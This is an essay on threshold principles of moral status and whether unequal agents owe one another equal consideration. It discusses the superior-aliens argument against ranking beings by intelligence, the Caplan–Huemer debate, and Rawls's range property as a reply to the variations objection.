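# Cognitive-capacity thresholds for moral status and cooperation among unequal agents

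## What a threshold principle says

A threshold principle of moral status holds that a being has a claim to full moral consideration once it has enough of certain mental capacities, even if other beings have far more of them. Philosophers have used such principles mainly to reconcile two common convictions: that adult humans are moral equals although their abilities differ, and that people count for more than most other animals. The principles also apply to beings far more capable than humans, such as enhanced people or intelligent aliens, so they bear on whether agents of very unequal ability would have reason to accept a rule that protects the weaker ones.

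### Moral status and full moral status

An entity has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others have reasons to treat it in certain ways. A coffee mug has no moral status, so someone who smashes it may wrong the owner but cannot wrong the mug. This example comes from *Comparisons of capacity for welfare and moral status across species*, a study by the research organisation Rethink Priorities on how to divide resources among animals and people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Grounds of Moral Status* adds that the reasons that make up moral status are impartial, which becomes important once agents differ in ability. Impartial reasons hold for every moral agent, human or Martian, and do not depend on contracts or personal ties. A parent has one reason not to kill a child because the child is theirs, and another, shared by any stranger, because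 the child has moral status.

Many philosophers think that moral status comes in degrees. They call the highest degree full moral status and usually ascribe it to adult humans. There is a strong presumption against interfering with a being that has this status. Others may not kill it, experiment on it or directly make it suffer, even to save several beings with the same status. The presumption may be overridden in extreme cases, such as when a very large number of lives is at stake, but even then there is something to regret. Some authors add a strong reason to aid such beings, though other considerations can outweigh this reason more easily than they can outweigh the ban on killing. Fewer add a strong reason to treat such beings fairly, so that when two of them would benefit similarly from some good, each has a claim to a share. In the Encyclopedia's example, a farmer need not worry about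 fairness when dividing feed between cows and chickens.

All beings with full moral status have it equally. On one reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Jeff McMahan, killing any of them is equally wrong, other things being equal, whatever the victim's age, intelligence or temperament.

However, equal status does not always call for equal treatment. *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status* (Douglas, 2012) describes a model, which David DeGrazia tentatively defends, on which all sentient beings have the same status but agents owe more to those with more or stronger interests. On this model, someone who can rescue either a human or a dog should normally choose the human because of the human's interests, not because the human has higher status. Full status also does not guarantee independence. On the ordinary view, a seven-year-old has full status, but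 adults may still overrule the child for the child's own good. A far more capable agent could presumably grant adult humans full status and still manage parts of their lives, unless some further principle about autonomy forbade it.

### Which capacity, and what it is not

A status-conferring capacity is the mental ability that, according to a given theory, gives a being its moral status. The Encyclopedia and *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, a paper on whether anyone can justify drawing such lines in one place and not another, record these main candidates:

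- Sentience, the ability to feel pleasure and pain. Peter Singer holds that the comparable interests of all sentient beings count equally.
- Self-awareness. Michael Tooley's version is awareness of oneself as a continuing subject of mental states.
- Caring. Agnieszka Jaworska argues that the emotional capacity to care about something, as distinct from merely desiring it, is enough for full status.
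- Autonomy. For Immanuel Kant, the capacity to set ends through practical reasoning gives every rational being its dignity.
- The giving and heeding of reasons. Allen Buchanan points to the capacity for mutual accountability, in which beings offer one another reasons and respond to them.

A threshold set at sentience includes most animals, while one set at autonomy excludes infants. It also matters whether a theory treats its capacity as necessary for moral status or only sufficient. Jaworska claims only that caring is sufficient for full status, so a being that doesn't care might still have full status on other grounds. Kant recognised no status below full status, so on his view a being without autonomy has none. Mogensen observes in *Once More Without Feeling* that many philosophers think a being must be conscious to have any moral status, but that the number who doubt this seems to be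 growing.

None of the five is the same as general intelligence. Some of them require a fair amount of it, but a being might be very good at solving problems without feeling anything or caring how its life goes. Rethink Priorities lists general intelligence among a dozen or so features that may bear on a being's moral value, alongside sociability, creativity and self-governance, and points out that real animals can have some of these without others. Octopuses, for example, are highly intelligent but deeply asocial. Singer denies that the lower intelligence of other animals allows people to discount their interests. On his view, mental powers still affect how much a being has at stake, since a human dying of cancer understands what is happening and so is likely to suffer more than a mouse would.

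Power is also distinct from cognitive capacity. A paralysed person may reason, care and plan as well as anyone yet have almost no means of harming or helping others, and a storm can destroy a city though it has no mind. Some moral theories tie protection to power. Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, gives the example of David Gauthier's mutual-advantage contractarianism, which holds that moral rules are those self-interested agents would accept because each gains from them. Under such a theory, beings that cannot make credible threats or offers get little or no consideration, however rich their mental lives.

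### Three rules for three agents

Suppose that c measures how much of the relevant capacity an agent has and, for simplicity, that intelligence rises and falls with it. Agent A has a capacity of 10, agent B has 100 and agent C has 10,000.

The relative-intelligence rule lets an agent discount the interests of those sufficiently less intelligent than itself. A deciding agent i may discount an affected agent j whenever c(i)/c(j) ≥ R, where R is the smallest ratio that the rule counts as large enough. If R is 10, C may discount both A and B, B may discount A, and A may discount nobody. Whether B's interests may be discounted therefore depends on who is deciding, since A must give them full weight but C need not.

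On the scalar view, moral status rises with the degree of the capacity. In symbols, s(j) = f(c(j)), where f is any increasing function. If status is proportional to capacity and C's status is 1, then B's is 0.01 and A's is 0.001. Rethink Priorities multiplies a being's welfare by weights of this kind, between 0 and 1. With the weights above, a loss of 1,000 units to A would matter as much as a loss of one unit to C. The formula does not depend on who is judging, so A must treat C's interests as a thousand times weightier than its own comparable interests. The differences in status can be much smaller, because the function need not be linear, as Timmer (2023) notes in *On the Idea of Degrees of Moral Status*. If status followed the base-10 logarithm of capacity, A, B and C would have statuses of 1, 2 and 4.

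The threshold view sets a level T and gives the same status to everyone at or above it: s(j) = 1 if c(j) ≥ T, and less than 1 otherwise. With T at 8, all three agents have full status, but an agent with a capacity of 7 would not. C owes A whatever it owes B, and A owes C no more than C owes A. These verdicts would not change if C did not exist, or if there were a fourth agent with a capacity of a million.

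| | Relative-intelligence rule (R = 10) | Scalar view (proportional) | Threshold view (T = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | i may discount j if c(i)/c(j) ≥ R | s(j) = c(j)/10,000 | s(j) = 1 if c(j) ≥ T |
| What C owes A | C may discount A's interests | A's interests weigh 1/1,000 of C's own | Full status |
| What C owes B | C may discount B's interests | B's interests weigh 1/100 of C's own | Full status |
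| What B owes A | B may discount A's interests | A's interests weigh 1/10 of B's own | Full status |
| What A owes C | Full weight | C's interests weigh 1,000 times A's own | Full status |

Under the relative-intelligence rule, the duty of mutual respect is not transitive. If R rises to 500, A and B must respect each other because the ratio between them is only 10, and so must B and C, whose ratio is 100. Yet C may still discount A, because their ratio is 1,000. Strictly speaking, the rule does not assign anyone a moral status, because a being's status gives reasons to every agent, while A has claims against B but not against C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same objection to theories that base protection on special relationships, because they describe the reasons of particular agents without explaining the being's own status. A defender of the rule could answer that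 moral standing is partly relational. The philosopher Sencerz allows that obligations may depend on the levels of both parties, and gives the example of the religious doctrine that whatever humans receive from God is grace and never something God owes them.

Few philosophers have defended strict versions of the scalar view. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, describes one in which a being's protection against sacrifice is proportionate to how much it has of a "base property" such as autonomy, but knows of no one who holds it. Kagan's *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics* has since come closer to this view. It argues that the features underlying moral status come in degrees, and that beings with more of them should count for more unless there is some special explanation why not. The rival position, which Kagan calls unitarianism, gives people and animals the same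 status. In the terms used here, it is a threshold view with T set very low.

### Several lines, and slopes between them

A theory can set more than one threshold. Timmer describes threshold theories by how they divide the scale of capacity into ranges and whether status within each range is constant or rises with capacity. John Rawls used the term "range property" for a property that everything in a constant-status range has equally.

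The simplest threshold principle draws a single line and treats all beings above it as equals. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* classifies Tom Regan's theory as one of this kind. In that theory, every "subject-of-a-life" has moral status, and how far a being exceeds the minimum does not affect its status. McMahan's account of killing has several tiers, and killing a being above a certain level of psychological capacity is worse than killing one below it. In the example, a second line at 1,000 would put C alone in a higher tier and leave A and B as equals below it. Philosophers disagree about whether post-persons, hypothetical beings with a higher status than persons, are possible.

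Hybrid views make status equal over some ranges of capacity and graded over others, usually equal above the threshold and graded below it. Suppose that a being with capacity c has a status of 1 if c is at least 8, and c/16 otherwise. A being at 4 then has a status of 0.25, a being just short of 8 has almost 0.5, and a being at 8 has 1. A jump that large is open to the arbitrariness objection, that nothing justifies placing it at 8 rather than slightly lower. The reverse arrangement, which places one group above another and then ranks beings within the higher group, is also coherent. The paper's example is a racist or sexist theory that places all humans above animals and some humans above others.

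Actual theories can be hard to classify. The same paper lists Kagan's as a scalar view with a single tier, while Timmer counts it among those with several thresholds. Both classifications are defensible, because the underlying features vary by degree in Kagan's theory, but for practical purposes Kagan conjectures that there are about six levels of status. Kagan would normally assign animals to these levels by species or some broader group, since nobody can study each animal's psychology before dealing with it.

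A threshold can also change the kind of rule that applies, and for weak agents this matters more than the number of tiers. *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from Nozick's 1974 book, considers a position labelled "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". It permits sacrificing an animal whenever the benefit to others exceeds the loss, but forbids using a person for the benefit of others. Nozick called the position too minimal and worried that it made animals too subordinate. By contrast, what Arneson calls Threshold Utilitarianism only gives extra weight to the interests of every being above the threshold. Under that rule A and C count equally, unit for unit, but if C would gain a thousand times what A would lose, A must give way, perhaps with its life. Nozick calls beings that profit this much from the sacrifice of others "utility monsters". Equal weight alone gives A little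 protection against them. Full moral status, as philosophers usually understand it, gives A much more, because its presumption against killing still holds when someone else would gain enormously.

### Truth and adoption

Whether a threshold principle is true is a separate question from whether agents would have reason to adopt it. If a capacity of 8 confers full status, then C wrongs A by using A as a tool, even when C profits from it and has nothing to fear. Whether A, B and C would have reason to adopt the principle depends on their aims and circumstances, and on whether each would do well to follow it given what the others are likely to do.

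The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with two cases. People might treat infants as having full status because infants treated harshly would grow into adults who mistreat others, a point it takes from Joel Feinberg. They might do the same for people with cognitive impairments because anyone may become impaired later. These could be excellent reasons, but they are not for the sake of the infant or the impaired person, so they do not show that either has full status. Similarly, A, B and C might all find it worthwhile to settle on 8 as a convention to avoid damaging conflict, although no moral fact singles out that number.

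Gauthier's theory removes the gap by deriving moral rules from what self-interested agents would rationally agree to, so it doesn't need to explain what makes all persons equal. Arneson grants that some readers may see this simplicity as an advantage. But A has little to offer C and little to threaten it with, and under Gauthier's theory a capacity of 10 does nothing by itself to make up for this.

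## The argument from superior aliens against ranking by intelligence

People who defend eating meat often point out that humans are far more intelligent than cows or pigs. Critics reply by imagining aliens who are as far above humans as humans are above farm animals, and who want to eat humans. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If much greater intelligence gives humans the right to use animals for food, then aliens who surpass humans by as wide a margin would have the right to use humans for food.
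2. Such aliens would have no right to use humans for food.
3. Therefore, greater intelligence does not give humans the right to use animals for food.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it removes only one justification for using animals, and someone who accepts it can still look for another. The argument works even if no aliens exist, because a rule about what the more intelligent may do to the less intelligent covers every possible pair of beings, so an imagined pair can count against it.

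### Harris's aliens and Rorty's question

John Harris gave an early version of the argument in a 1971 essay on killing animals for food. The animal-ethics blogger KBJ reproduces the passage in *The Argument from Superior Aliens' Invasion*. Beings from another planet land on Earth and consider themselves as superior to humans as humans feel themselves to be to other animals. Harris asked whether they would have the right to treat humans as humans treat the animals they breed and kill for food. The passage never mentions intelligence, and the aliens may be wrong about their superiority. A meat-eater could therefore answer that humans really are superior to cows, while the aliens only believe they are superior to humans. Versions that stipulate that the aliens are more intelligent than humans rule out that answer.

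In *Richard Rorty* (2007), the economist Greg Mankiw recalls a version of this argument that the philosopher Rorty set as an essay topic in an introductory course at Princeton. Aliens with "vastly superior intelligence to humans" land on Earth to eat people. Students had to find an argument that would convince the aliens not to, but would not apply equally to eating beef. Mankiw wrote this more than 30 years after taking the course and introduced the wording as "something like this", so the attribution rests on one former student's memory.

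Rorty's question also raises the problem of how to persuade the aliens not to eat humans. The philosopher Peter Fosl (2007), answering a reader who asked about it, denied that intelligence alone settles a being's standing. Fosl would appeal to the projects and forms of life that people share, such as science, friendship and family, and to how much these matter to them. Humans' ability to offer the aliens arguments might itself count in humans' favour. But if the aliens could not sympathise with any of this, Fosl thinks humans would be "done for", even if the two species were equally intelligent. Premise 2 is only that the aliens would have no right to eat humans, so it could still be true even if nobody could dissuade them.

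### The reply from personhood

The philosopher Michael Martin (1976), in *A Critique Of Moral Vegetarianism*, agreed that the aliens would do wrong but denied that this commits anyone to vegetarianism. The essay first appeared in the fall 1976 issue of *Reason Papers*. *Moral Vegetarianism, Part 1 of 13* (KBJ, 2009) began a series that reprints it with comments.

Martin replies to Harris that most humans, and presumably all of the aliens, are persons, while most animals probably are not. If being a person is what gives a being a right to life, then humans may kill most animals and the aliens may not kill humans, without inconsistency. Suppose that agent A in the numerical example, with a capacity of 10, is a typical human, that C, with 10,000, is an alien, and that a cow has a capacity of 1. If the threshold is 8, the cow falls below it, and the human and the alien have equal status. The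 alien has 1,000 times the human's capacity and the human only ten times the cow's, but neither ratio affects the result.

Martin can therefore accept the numbered argument in full. It shows that being cleverer than one's victim is no justification, whereas Martin's justification is that the victim is not a person. KBJ sets out the remaining dispute as three claims that cannot all be true:

- No morally relevant difference between humans and animals would justify humans in eating animals without also justifying superior aliens in eating humans.
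- It is wrong for superior aliens to eat humans.
- It is not wrong for humans to eat animals.

Harris keeps the claim that there is no relevant difference and concludes that eating animals is wrong, while Martin keeps the claim that eating animals is permissible and concludes that there is a relevant difference. KBJ asks whether anyone would avoid both conclusions by saying that the aliens may eat humans.

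Martin's reply is only a limited defence of eating meat. It shows that the two judgements are consistent if personhood grounds the right to life, but it does not show that personhood grounds that right. It also covers only killing that causes the animals no pain and preserves the ecological balance, which excludes most modern farming. Martin says only that most humans are persons, so the reply does not explain what protects the rest.

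Vegetarians may need such a distinction too. In another of Martin's examples, a castaway with a gun is on an island with edible birds and no edible plants. A moderate vegetarian would allow the castaway to shoot the birds, but not to shoot people if the island had people instead, and so must also explain the difference.

### The Caplan–Huemer exchange

Martin's line determines who has a right to life. In October 2016 the economist Bryan Caplan defended a similar view about suffering in a debate with the philosopher Michael Huemer on the blog EconLog. Caplan held that as the sufferer's intelligence rises, the badness of the suffering rises much faster. If cows gave people no enjoyment, he would sacrifice a million of them to save one creature of normal human intelligence. This steep increase matters because humans farm so many animals. Huemer had argued that even if their pain were only a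 thousandth as bad as human pain, the meat industry would be as bad as torturing 50 million people in concentration camps.

Huemer responded with a graph of the badness of pain against the intelligence of the creature that feels it. The curve starts almost flat, rises about a millionfold somewhere between a typical cow and a typical human, and then turns almost flat again. Caplan's position depends on the steep rise, because otherwise the pain of billions of farm animals would outweigh the interests of a much smaller number of people. It also depends on the levelling off. If the curve kept climbing steeply, Einstein would count for vastly more than everyone else, and sufficiently clever aliens would be justified in torturing humans for minor amusement.

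Huemer granted that the theory is consistent but called it ad hoc. He thought nobody would find such a curve obvious without thinking of what it permits, and nobody had explained why the badness of pain should follow it. He argued that bias would easily explain why people believe it, since the rise comes after all the animals they like to eat and before any human. He compared it to a slave owner's theory on which a person's moral importance drops suddenly at a skin colour just darker than a suntanned European's. He found a straight line or a simple curve more natural. He also offered a rival theory, on which a pain is worse the more conscious it is. Cows may be less conscious than people, so their pain may be less bad, but he found it implausible that it could be a million times less so.

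In *Yet Another Reply to Huemer on the Ethical Treatment of Animals*, Caplan accepted that the graph accurately showed his view. He found it self-evident that creatures of human intelligence matter far more than cows or insects, and thought the slavery comparison failed because mental traits, unlike physical ones, affect moral value. He also saw no reason to think that a cow is less conscious of its pain than a person, and suggested that a simple mind might even attend to pain more closely, while a clever one wanders to other topics.

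Caplan added that the steep rise might be unnecessary, because the gap in intelligence between cows and people is so large that a straight line would give similar results. That may work for cows, but Caplan needs the curve to level off to condemn aliens who mistreat humans. On a straight line, an alien a million times as intelligent as a human would count for a million times as much, and could treat humans as Caplan would treat cows.

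David Friedman, in a comment below Huemer's post, questioned whether the curve's shape means anything, since nobody has a unit for measuring whether human intelligence is a million times an ant's. This is a good objection to the picture, because anyone can turn the steep rise into a gentle slope by stretching the scale between cow and human. But stretching the scale doesn't change the weights. A cow still counts for about a millionth of a human, and a human for nearly as much as the cleverest alien, so Huemer can still ask what justifies those weights.

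The two men resumed the debate in 2021, when Caplan ran a book club on Huemer's *Knowledge, Reality, and Value*. Caplan argued that *Star Wars* audiences readily accept that killing an Ewok is wrong, because Ewoks are intelligent, while killing a bantha matters little, because they are just alien animals. He also suggested that people give bad arguments for eating meat because they find the unimportance of animals so obvious that being asked for arguments confuses them. Huemer replied that people could defend any awful practice this way, since even terrible arguments for it would count as evidence that it was obviously right.

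Huemer also used examples to separate pain from intelligence. In one, two people have equally severe headaches, there is only one aspirin, and one of them has a higher IQ. Huemer sees no reason to think the cleverer person's pain is worse. This is a reason to doubt that pain matters more the more intelligent a person is, but it doesn't challenge the view that pain matters equally for everyone above a threshold of intelligence. In an earlier version of the example, from Huemer's *Dialogues on Ethical Vegetarianism* (2018), a meat-eating student called M points out that both people are above the line and so count equally.

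Huemer's other case is harder for M. A hospital runs out of anaesthetic and offers a surgical patient a drug that temporarily but drastically lowers intelligence without reducing pain. If pain matters only when the sufferer is intelligent, the patient has no reason to worry about the pain. Someone could reply that the patient keeps the underlying capacity for intelligence, or will soon be intelligent again, but that is a strange explanation of why the pain matters. Martin doesn't face this difficulty, because his threshold concerns killing and he assumes that the animals feel no pain. An intelligence threshold is therefore easier to defend as a condition for a right to life than as a condition for pain to be seriously bad.

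### What the argument rules out

The claim that only a threshold can condemn the aliens comes from a reader who signed as "B K" and posted it on 13 July 2021, in a comment below Caplan's book-club entry on animal ethics. Caplan reprinted part of the comment in a later post, and Huemer quoted its opening with the words "Good point", so readers may mistake the claim for Caplan's or Huemer's.

B K starts from the possibility that intelligence has no upper limit, or an extremely high one. If moral weight keeps rising with intelligence, one can always imagine aliens so intelligent that torturing humans for their own mild amusement would not be wrong. This is true even if moral weight rises only logarithmically, because a logarithmic curve eventually passes any level. B K concludes that condemning the aliens requires a hard threshold rather than a smooth curve.

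This conclusion is too strong, because a smooth curve can approach a ceiling without reaching it. For example, let a being with capacity c have the weight s(c) = c⁹/(c⁹ + 5⁹). This curve has the shape of Huemer's graph and no jumps. A cow with a capacity of 1 has a weight of about one two-millionth, and a human with a capacity of 10 has a weight of 0.998. No alien can have a weight above 1, so none can outweigh a human by more than about 0.2 per cent.

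| View | Cow (1) and human (10) | Human (10) and alien (10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Relative-intelligence rule, R = 10 | The human may discount the cow | The alien may discount the human |
| Scalar view, proportional | The cow counts for 1/10 of the human | The human counts for 1/1,000 of the alien |
| Scalar view, levelling off | The cow counts for about 1/2,000,000 of the human | The human counts for about 0.998 of the alien |
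| Threshold view, T = 8 | Only the human has full status | Equal status |
| Threshold view, T = 1 | Equal status | Equal status |

Anyone who accepts premise 2 must reject the relative-intelligence rule. Raising R does not save the rule. If R were 5,000, the alien in the table could no longer discount the human, but an alien with a capacity of 50,000 could.

Under the proportional scalar view, the alien must still weigh its gain against a thousandth of the human's loss, and a meal might not be worth that much. But the fraction shrinks as the aliens become more intelligent, so supporters of this view must accept that some possible aliens would be permitted to farm humans for very small benefits. One reader thought Caplan had accepted something similar, and apologised after Caplan pointed to his endorsement of the graph. A scalar view that levels off avoids this result, as does a threshold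 view with its line at or below the human level.

The argument gives no further reason to choose one of these views over another. It rules out a threshold above typical humans, but only because premise 2 already assumes that humans are protected. It does not establish how far below humans the threshold should be. A threshold at either 8 or 1 makes the aliens' conduct wrong, but only the threshold at 1 also makes it wrong to farm cattle for beef.

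Rhys Southan, in *Why An Alien Invasion Is No Argument For Animal Rights*, objects that the thought experiment is "something of a cheat" because it puts people in the animals' place but lets them keep their human minds. Cows in a slaughterhouse do not feel the existential anguish that people would. This gives a meat-eater a reason to treat the two cases differently, based on what the victims suffer rather than how clever their killers are. The reason is limited, however, because Southan grants that animals also suffer and want to live.

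Southan also points out that a principle protecting humans only from being eaten would do little for them. Aliens who followed vegan ethics could still take all the crops, clear human cities to build their own, and poison humans who came back for food, just as vegetable farmers poison pests. The aliens would foresee the resulting famine without intending it.

### Whether people draw the line just below themselves

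Huemer's charge of convenience applies to any line that puts humans on one side and the animals they use on the other. In Huemer's *Dialogues*, M cannot say how much intelligence the threshold requires but is sure that no animal M likes to eat has enough. M first proposes that animals' interests count for a thousandth of humans'. The vegetarian, V, replies that people kill 74 billion land animals a year, which at that rate is like torturing and killing 74 million people. M immediately changes the fraction to a millionth, which would reduce the figure to 74,000. M is a caricature, though Huemer's notes trace several of the views to Caplan's posts. The episode suggests that a useful test is whether people move the line when they learn what it would require them to give up.

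Caplan has not moved his line, and he does not draw it by species. In his last rejoinder of 2021, he protects Vulcans and Ewoks as well as humans. He also opposes the factory farming of primates, "if such exists". These concessions don't answer the suspicion of self-interest, because they require him to give up almost nothing. People whose views have led them to give something up are better evidence. Huemer is a vegan, and Fosl mostly refuses beef. Mankiw gave up meat for several weeks after writing Rorty's essay, then went back to it because he "ignobly put the question out of mind", without having found an answer. These cases show that people can draw the line well below themselves, and that self-interest can also work by turning their attention elsewhere. They are only anecdotes, and neither Caplan nor Huemer measured how far self-interest influences where people draw the line.

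Caplan's appeal to common opinion is weak evidence. He says that the great importance of human-level intelligence is self-evident to most creatures capable of understanding the idea. He also cites an online poll in which only 10 per cent of respondents said he was definitely wrong about a related principle that gives extra weight to beings that will normally become intelligent. But the creatures that can understand the idea are the ones that benefit from it, so their agreement cannot rule out a shared bias.

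However, a motive for believing something does not make it false. Caplan observes that utilitarians bring the same charge against wealthy people who deny that they must give all their surplus money to the poor, and that this does not prove they have that duty. KBJ, who disagrees with Martin about eating meat, refuses to speculate about Martin's motives on the grounds that philosophy deals with reasons, not causes. Bias matters most when a view rests on intuition alone, because it gives another explanation of why the intuition seems compelling. It therefore weakens Caplan's position more than Martin's, since Caplan treats his curve as needing no further explanation, while others can examine Martin's appeal to personhood on its merits.

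In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams doubts that most people rely on such a line. When racists and sexists had to justify themselves, they rationalised their prejudice by claiming that their victims were intellectually and morally weak. But people who favour humans usually treat "it's a human being" as a reason by itself, without mentioning language or intelligence. Williams argues that this preference need not imply that humans are more important absolutely, only that they are more important to other humans. If so, many people have no threshold that they could have fitted to their interests. But a preference for one's own kind gives humans no argument against aliens who prefer their own kind in the same way.

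The suspicion that people choose self-serving thresholds is an objection to where they put the threshold, not to having one. A threshold at sentience would go against most humans' interests, so it could hardly be self-serving. Aliens could also choose a threshold that suits them. In Lisa Kretz's story *The Allegory of the Alien Invasion*, telepathic aliens farm humans for meat and milk, and the human narrator guesses that they feel entitled to because humans lack their telepathic language. The aliens could defend this with a threshold principle on which all telepaths are equal, however much their abilities differ. To show that personhood is a better threshold, humans would need to explain why it matters to the wrongness of killing and telepathy does not, without relying on the fact that humans are persons and not telepaths.

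## Why differences above the line might not count

If humans can explain why being a person matters to the wrongness of killing, they will probably cite capacities such as reasoning, planning and acting on moral considerations, which some people have far more of than others. The variations objection is that if having more of these capacities gives humans stronger protection than cows, it should seemingly also give a brilliant human stronger protection than a dull one, and a superior alien stronger protection than either. The differences among typical humans may be small enough to ignore, but agent C in the numerical example has a thousand times the capacity of agent A.

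### The variations objection

Arneson calls the difficulty the Singer Problem, because Peter Singer pointed out that ranking humans above animals by mental ability weakens the case for equality among humans. Arneson compares threshold views to a theory on which height determines moral status, taller is better, and everyone over six feet tall has full and equal moral status. The theory is coherent, but its supporters need to explain why someone seven feet tall does not outrank someone who barely qualifies.

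In *Challenges to Human Equality*, McMahan (2008) asks the same question about a view McMahan had earlier tried to defend, that it is equally wrong to kill anyone above a certain level of self-consciousness and rationality. McMahan distinguishes the "separation problem" of finding a morally important difference between all humans and all other animals from the "equality problem" of showing that all humans matter equally. Someone who could defend a line between persons and animals would still have to show that everyone above it is equal.

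McMahan also describes a hybrid version with two lines, in which protection rises with capacity between the lines and is the same for everyone above the upper one. A growing child then gains status gradually instead of all at once. But this makes the variations objection harder to answer, because each small increase in capacity strengthens a being's protection between the lines, while even large increases have no effect above the upper one.

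Kirby (2024), in *The Problem of Basic Equality*, sets out the reasoning in general form:

1. If a human has a basic moral property, such as worth, some non-moral fact about that human must help to explain why.
2. The most plausible candidates, such as rationality, sentience, empathy and a sense of justice, come in degrees, and humans have them to different degrees.
3. If a property that comes in degrees explains a moral property that also comes in degrees, then more of the one should bring more of the other, other things being equal.
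4. So, other things being equal, humans are not equal in any basic moral property.

Step 3 states what Arneson calls a "pressure of reason", a presumption that a good enough explanation can defeat. For example, age qualifies people to vote, but an 80-year-old has no more votes than an 18-year-old. Legislators choose a voting age for practical purposes, and they can explain why giving extra votes to the old would not serve those purposes. But moral status is supposed to follow from what a being is like, so defenders of a threshold cannot simply stipulate that further capacity adds nothing.

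Arneson imagines a being with very little brain power that sets itself a goal once a decade, three times in its life, and the goal is always "lunch, now". An ordinary adult sets thousands of goals and weighs complicated alternatives. If the capacity to set ends gives a being full status, both beings have full status, but hardly anyone would treat them as equals. Arneson concludes that what matters is the ability to set sensible ends at a reasonable pace while taking complex considerations into account, and that people plainly differ in how well they can do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about potential, since one infant may have the potential to set many ends and another only a few. It adds that accounts based on personal relationships face a similar problem, because relationships can be stronger or weaker.

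A defender of the threshold could set the line high enough to exclude the being that wants lunch. Arneson replies by imagining someone who claims that the difference between the most perceptive saints and the most unreflective villains is as significant as the difference between people who barely qualify as persons and beings that narrowly miss. He asks what is wrong with this claim. Defenders of equality above the line have given several answers.

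### Rawls's range property

John Rawls gave the best-known answer in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He held that moral persons have a claim to equal justice, and he defined them by two capacities. The first is the capacity for a conception of the good, or the ability to form a view of what is worthwhile in life and pursue it rationally. The second is the capacity for a sense of justice, or the ability to understand principles of justice together with a normally effective desire to act on them. People can have these capacities to different degrees, but Rawls required only a minimum for a claim to equal justice. He never specified that minimum, though he thought the overwhelming majority of humans would meet it.

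Rawls used a geometric example to show how people with unequal powers could still equally be moral persons. Some points inside a circle lie nearer the centre than others, but none is more inside the circle than any other. Being inside the circle is a range property, and so is being a moral person. A and C can therefore have that property equally even though C's powers are far greater.

The example shows that unequal things can share a property equally, but not that this property matters morally while distance from the centre does not. Critics have therefore accused Rawls of assuming what he had to prove. Arneson notes that people vary in how committed they are to fairness and in how well they can work out what is fair, and he finds no reason in Rawls for ignoring such differences above the minimum. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that if a capacity gives people status because it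 is valuable, a greater capacity must be more valuable.

D. A. Lloyd Thomas suspected that Rawls's argument was circular. Rawls derived principles of justice from the "original position", an imagined agreement among people who do not know their own talents or social position. He gave everyone in it an equal say because he took them to be equals, so he could not also use the agreement to show that they were equals.

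In a recent defence of Rawls, *Distributive justice, social cooperation, and the basis of equality*, Andersson points out that Rawls was discussing only distributive justice, which concerns how people who cooperate should share the resulting benefits and burdens. Rawls wrote that "those who can give justice are owed justice". To take part in a scheme with public rules, a person must be able to understand the rules and be willing to keep them, which requires a sense of justice. On this reading, the minimum capacity for a sense of justice matters because it lets someone join the practice in which questions of distributive justice arise. The argument does not depend on the capacity being valuable, so Christiano cannot infer that people with more of it have a higher status.

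This explains why extra capacity need not raise a person's status, but Andersson recognises that the argument leaves open whether more capable participants deserve a greater say in choosing the rules. In response, Andersson develops Rawls's remark that natural abilities are morally arbitrary. Nobody deserves their genes or upbringing, so it seems implausible that these could make one person worthy of more respect than another. Rawls used the same idea to argue that talented people do not automatically deserve a larger share of wealth, and Andersson suggests that anyone who accepts that argument should accept this one too.

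One objection is that meeting the minimum is also a matter of luck. Andersson replies that luck may affect status when there is a good explanation of why it should. The nature of cooperation explains why participants need a sense of justice, but it gives no reason to rank them by how much of it they have. This reply is reasonable, but someone could still argue that better participants deserve more consideration because they contribute more. Andersson thinks any such argument is unlikely to succeed, but does not claim to have ruled it out.

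The defence also has a narrow scope, since Andersson accepts that a similar argument for the whole of morality would be highly implausible. The defence therefore does not explain why killing one person is as wrong as killing another, which is central to full moral status. It also gives people who lack a sense of justice no claims of distributive justice, although Andersson allows that they may have other claims, such as to humanitarian aid. Christie Hartley objects that people with severe mental disabilities do cooperate, for instance by being companions to their families. Andersson answers that companionship is a different kind of cooperation from productive work under public rules, and that different principles govern it.

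### Capacities that people either have or lack

A defender of equality could avoid the variations objection by finding a capacity that does not vary. Arneson considers one from Harry Frankfurt, who held that persons differ from other agents in having second-order volitions, which are desires about which of their own desires should move them to act. A being either has such volitions or does not. But Arneson imagines a type of deer that, when in heat, feels a passing revulsion at its ordinary desire to graze and briefly wills that desire to stop. It never reflects on this and is otherwise like other deer. Few people would think this makes it a person. Arneson also imagines rational aliens whose desires always agree with their judgement, so they never need desires about their desires. These aliens do seem to be persons. Having second-order volitions is therefore not important enough to determine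 moral status.

Kirby thinks that many recent defenders of equality have used the same strategy without noticing how it differs from Rawls's. Being more than ten metres long is a range property, and anyone who relies on it must explain why the line is at ten and not nine. Having a length, to any degree at all, is what Kirby calls a bare property, and nobody has to choose a minimum for it.

In his own defence of equality, for example, Christiano argues that humans can reflect on the norms that govern their conduct and beliefs, that other animals seem unable to do this at all, and that beings with this ability do not exist merely for others to use. George Sher bases equality on having a consciousness, or subjective point of view. He holds that a person with complex plans has no greater interest in succeeding than a person with simple ones, as long as both are conscious subjects of the right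 kind. Jeremy Waldron finds the same structure in older writers. He reads Locke as basing equality on the ability to know God through abstract thought, and Hobbes as basing it on the fact that each person is a mortal threat others cannot dismiss.

Kirby objects that these replies may explain why differences in general intelligence don't matter, but each relies on another capacity that also varies. Some people reflect on norms more deeply than others. If the ability to reflect gives someone a right not to be used, Christiano still has to explain why a greater ability does not give a stronger right. He cannot reply that such rights never come in degrees, since many societies have ranked people by how far others may use them.

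Kantians have a similar difficulty. Kant wrote that he had once despised ignorant people and that Rousseau taught him to honour them. He based this honour on autonomy, the capacity to set ends through reason. Kantians can say that someone who chooses simple ends is as free to choose as someone who chooses elaborate ones. Skill in arithmetic, for instance, affects how well people carry out their choices but not whether they can make them. Arneson replies with the example of the being that wants lunch, which can also choose an end.

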